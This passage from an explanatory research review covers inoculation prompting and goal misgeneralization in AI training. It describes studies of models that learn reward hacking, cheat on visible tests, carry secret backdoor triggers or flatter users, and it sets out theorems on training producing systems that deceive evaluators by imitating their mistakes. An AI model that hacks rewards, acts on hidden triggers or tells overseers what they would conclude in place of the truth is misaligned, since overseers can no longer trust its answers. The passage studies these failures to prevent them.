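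The method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues tested it on datasets of insecure code, reward hacking, and odd but harmless preferences in art and music. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers to general questions in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A placebo prompt that described writing code but not the errors did not have this effect. The added prompt seems to give the model an alternative that is even easier to learn than general misbehaviour.

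The results of Wichers and colleagues come closer to ordinary goal misgeneralization. In the restaurant reviews, the best prompt stated the misleading link between ambience and high scores, and restored most of the accuracy lost to that link. Prompts that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, did much worse. In another experiment, they trained a model only on programs that passed the one visible test by cheating. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

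Designers can partly predict which inoculation prompts will work. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training and compared this with how well it prevented the behaviour afterwards. In four cases, the correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90. In a fifth, none of the inoculation prompts had any effect on the untrained model, so the method could not rank them.

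Small changes in wording can matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced the tendency to agree with users much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out emergent misalignment before training, perhaps because the models refuse harmful requests. The experimenters had to try ten rewordings to find a stronger prompt, which asked the model to play a villainous adviser.

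The unwanted trait also doesn't disappear. Tan and colleagues could still bring out broad misalignment with certain prompts, including one that mentioned only code. Inoculation made two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested more willing to misbehave when asked. Early experiments also suggested that the protection weakens with longer training. Both papers studied only models that learn by copying examples, so their results don't show whether the method works with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts.

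### Overlooked goals and unmeasured ease

A designer can compare only the goals she has thought of. Suppose she has shortened the cheese goal to 45 bits, so the odds favour it 32 to 1 over the 50-bit corner goal. If she has overlooked the goal "go to the nearest yellow object", and it takes 44 bits, the true odds are about 2 to 1 against the cheese goal.

Sometimes a rough description of the alternative is enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contained a secret trigger. An inoculation prompt that mentioned "an unusual token", without saying which one, largely disabled the trigger. Prompts that did not mention a trigger were much less effective.

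Language models can also suggest confounding goals. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) showed GPT-4 Turbo the paths of a partly trained maze mouse and asked how its training might go wrong. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified the problem that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location. This is encouraging, but the maze was already a published example of the problem and may have been in GPT-4's training data, so an unfamiliar environment would be a harder test.

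Nait El Barj and Sautory then had the mouse run in mazes with the cheese in random places. GPT-4 compared pairs of these runs, and they trained a new reward function on its preferences. The mouse finished training in the original mazes with this reward. For seven sizes of the region where the cheese could appear, it generalized better than a mouse trained with the ordinary reward, and for three others it did about equally well.

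There was no improvement when the cheese was always in the same square. The new reward may have penalized going to an empty corner, but the mouse never came across an empty corner in those mazes, so such a penalty could not have affected what it learned. The study describes only one mouse trained by each method, so differences between random seeds may explain some of the other results.

Ease is also hard to measure in advance. To find out whether agents learn the cheese or the corner faster, a designer needs mazes where the two are in different places and a reward that distinguishes them. But if she has such mazes, she can add them to the training, and a small share may be enough to determine which goal the agent learns. The relative-ease rule would be most useful when she can't do this, which is also when ease is hardest to measure. Measures that don't require training on each goal separately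 are therefore especially valuable. One of the few that experimenters have checked against the outcome is how strongly a prompt brings out a behaviour before training.

### When nobody can check the answer

Friedl and colleagues apply their lemma about ambiguous training to questions that people can't check. Suppose developers train a system to say whether programs are correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Her marks are all accurate during training, but subtle bugs in later programs would fool her. The goals "say whether the program is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" therefore earn the same reward throughout training.

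Their impossibility theorem concludes that training may produce the system that imitates the engineer instead of an honest one. It relies on these assumptions:

- The reward depends only on what the developers can observe, and goes to answers that match the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training, but would make some in at least one situation outside it.
- Training is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in every training situation. As far as the developers know, it could produce any of them.

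Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, and that each question is about the value of one variable. The proof uses a system whose answer in every situation is what the engineer would conclude. This system performs optimally in training, so an indifferent training method may produce it.

A second theorem reaches a stronger conclusion when the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Under some further conditions, *every* optimal agent is then dishonest, because repeating the mistakes earns more reward than correcting them. The flawed reward causes this dishonesty, and an inductive bias would help only if it were strong enough to outweigh the reward lost by correcting the mistakes.

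The impossibility theorem doesn't contradict the guarantee for minimax regret. The guarantee assumes that designers can train in situations where the goals differ and can reward the intended goal there, while Friedl and colleagues consider situations where the evaluator can't do that.

Their abstract's broad conclusion is that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour produces an honest agent "with certainty". This would be true even if the chance of failure were one in a million, so the theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely. The theorem also assumes indifference, which the easier-goal argument denies. If developers knew that their training method favoured honest agents over those that imitate the evaluator, the method would not be indifferent and the theorem would not apply.

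To use this approach, developers would need to know which of the two goals is easier for the network, a comparison Friedl and colleagues do not make. An honest system only has to report what it already believes, while one that imitates the engineer also needs a model of her mistakes. But a system pretrained on human writing may already have such a model, in which case the two goals might differ in complexity by only a few bits.
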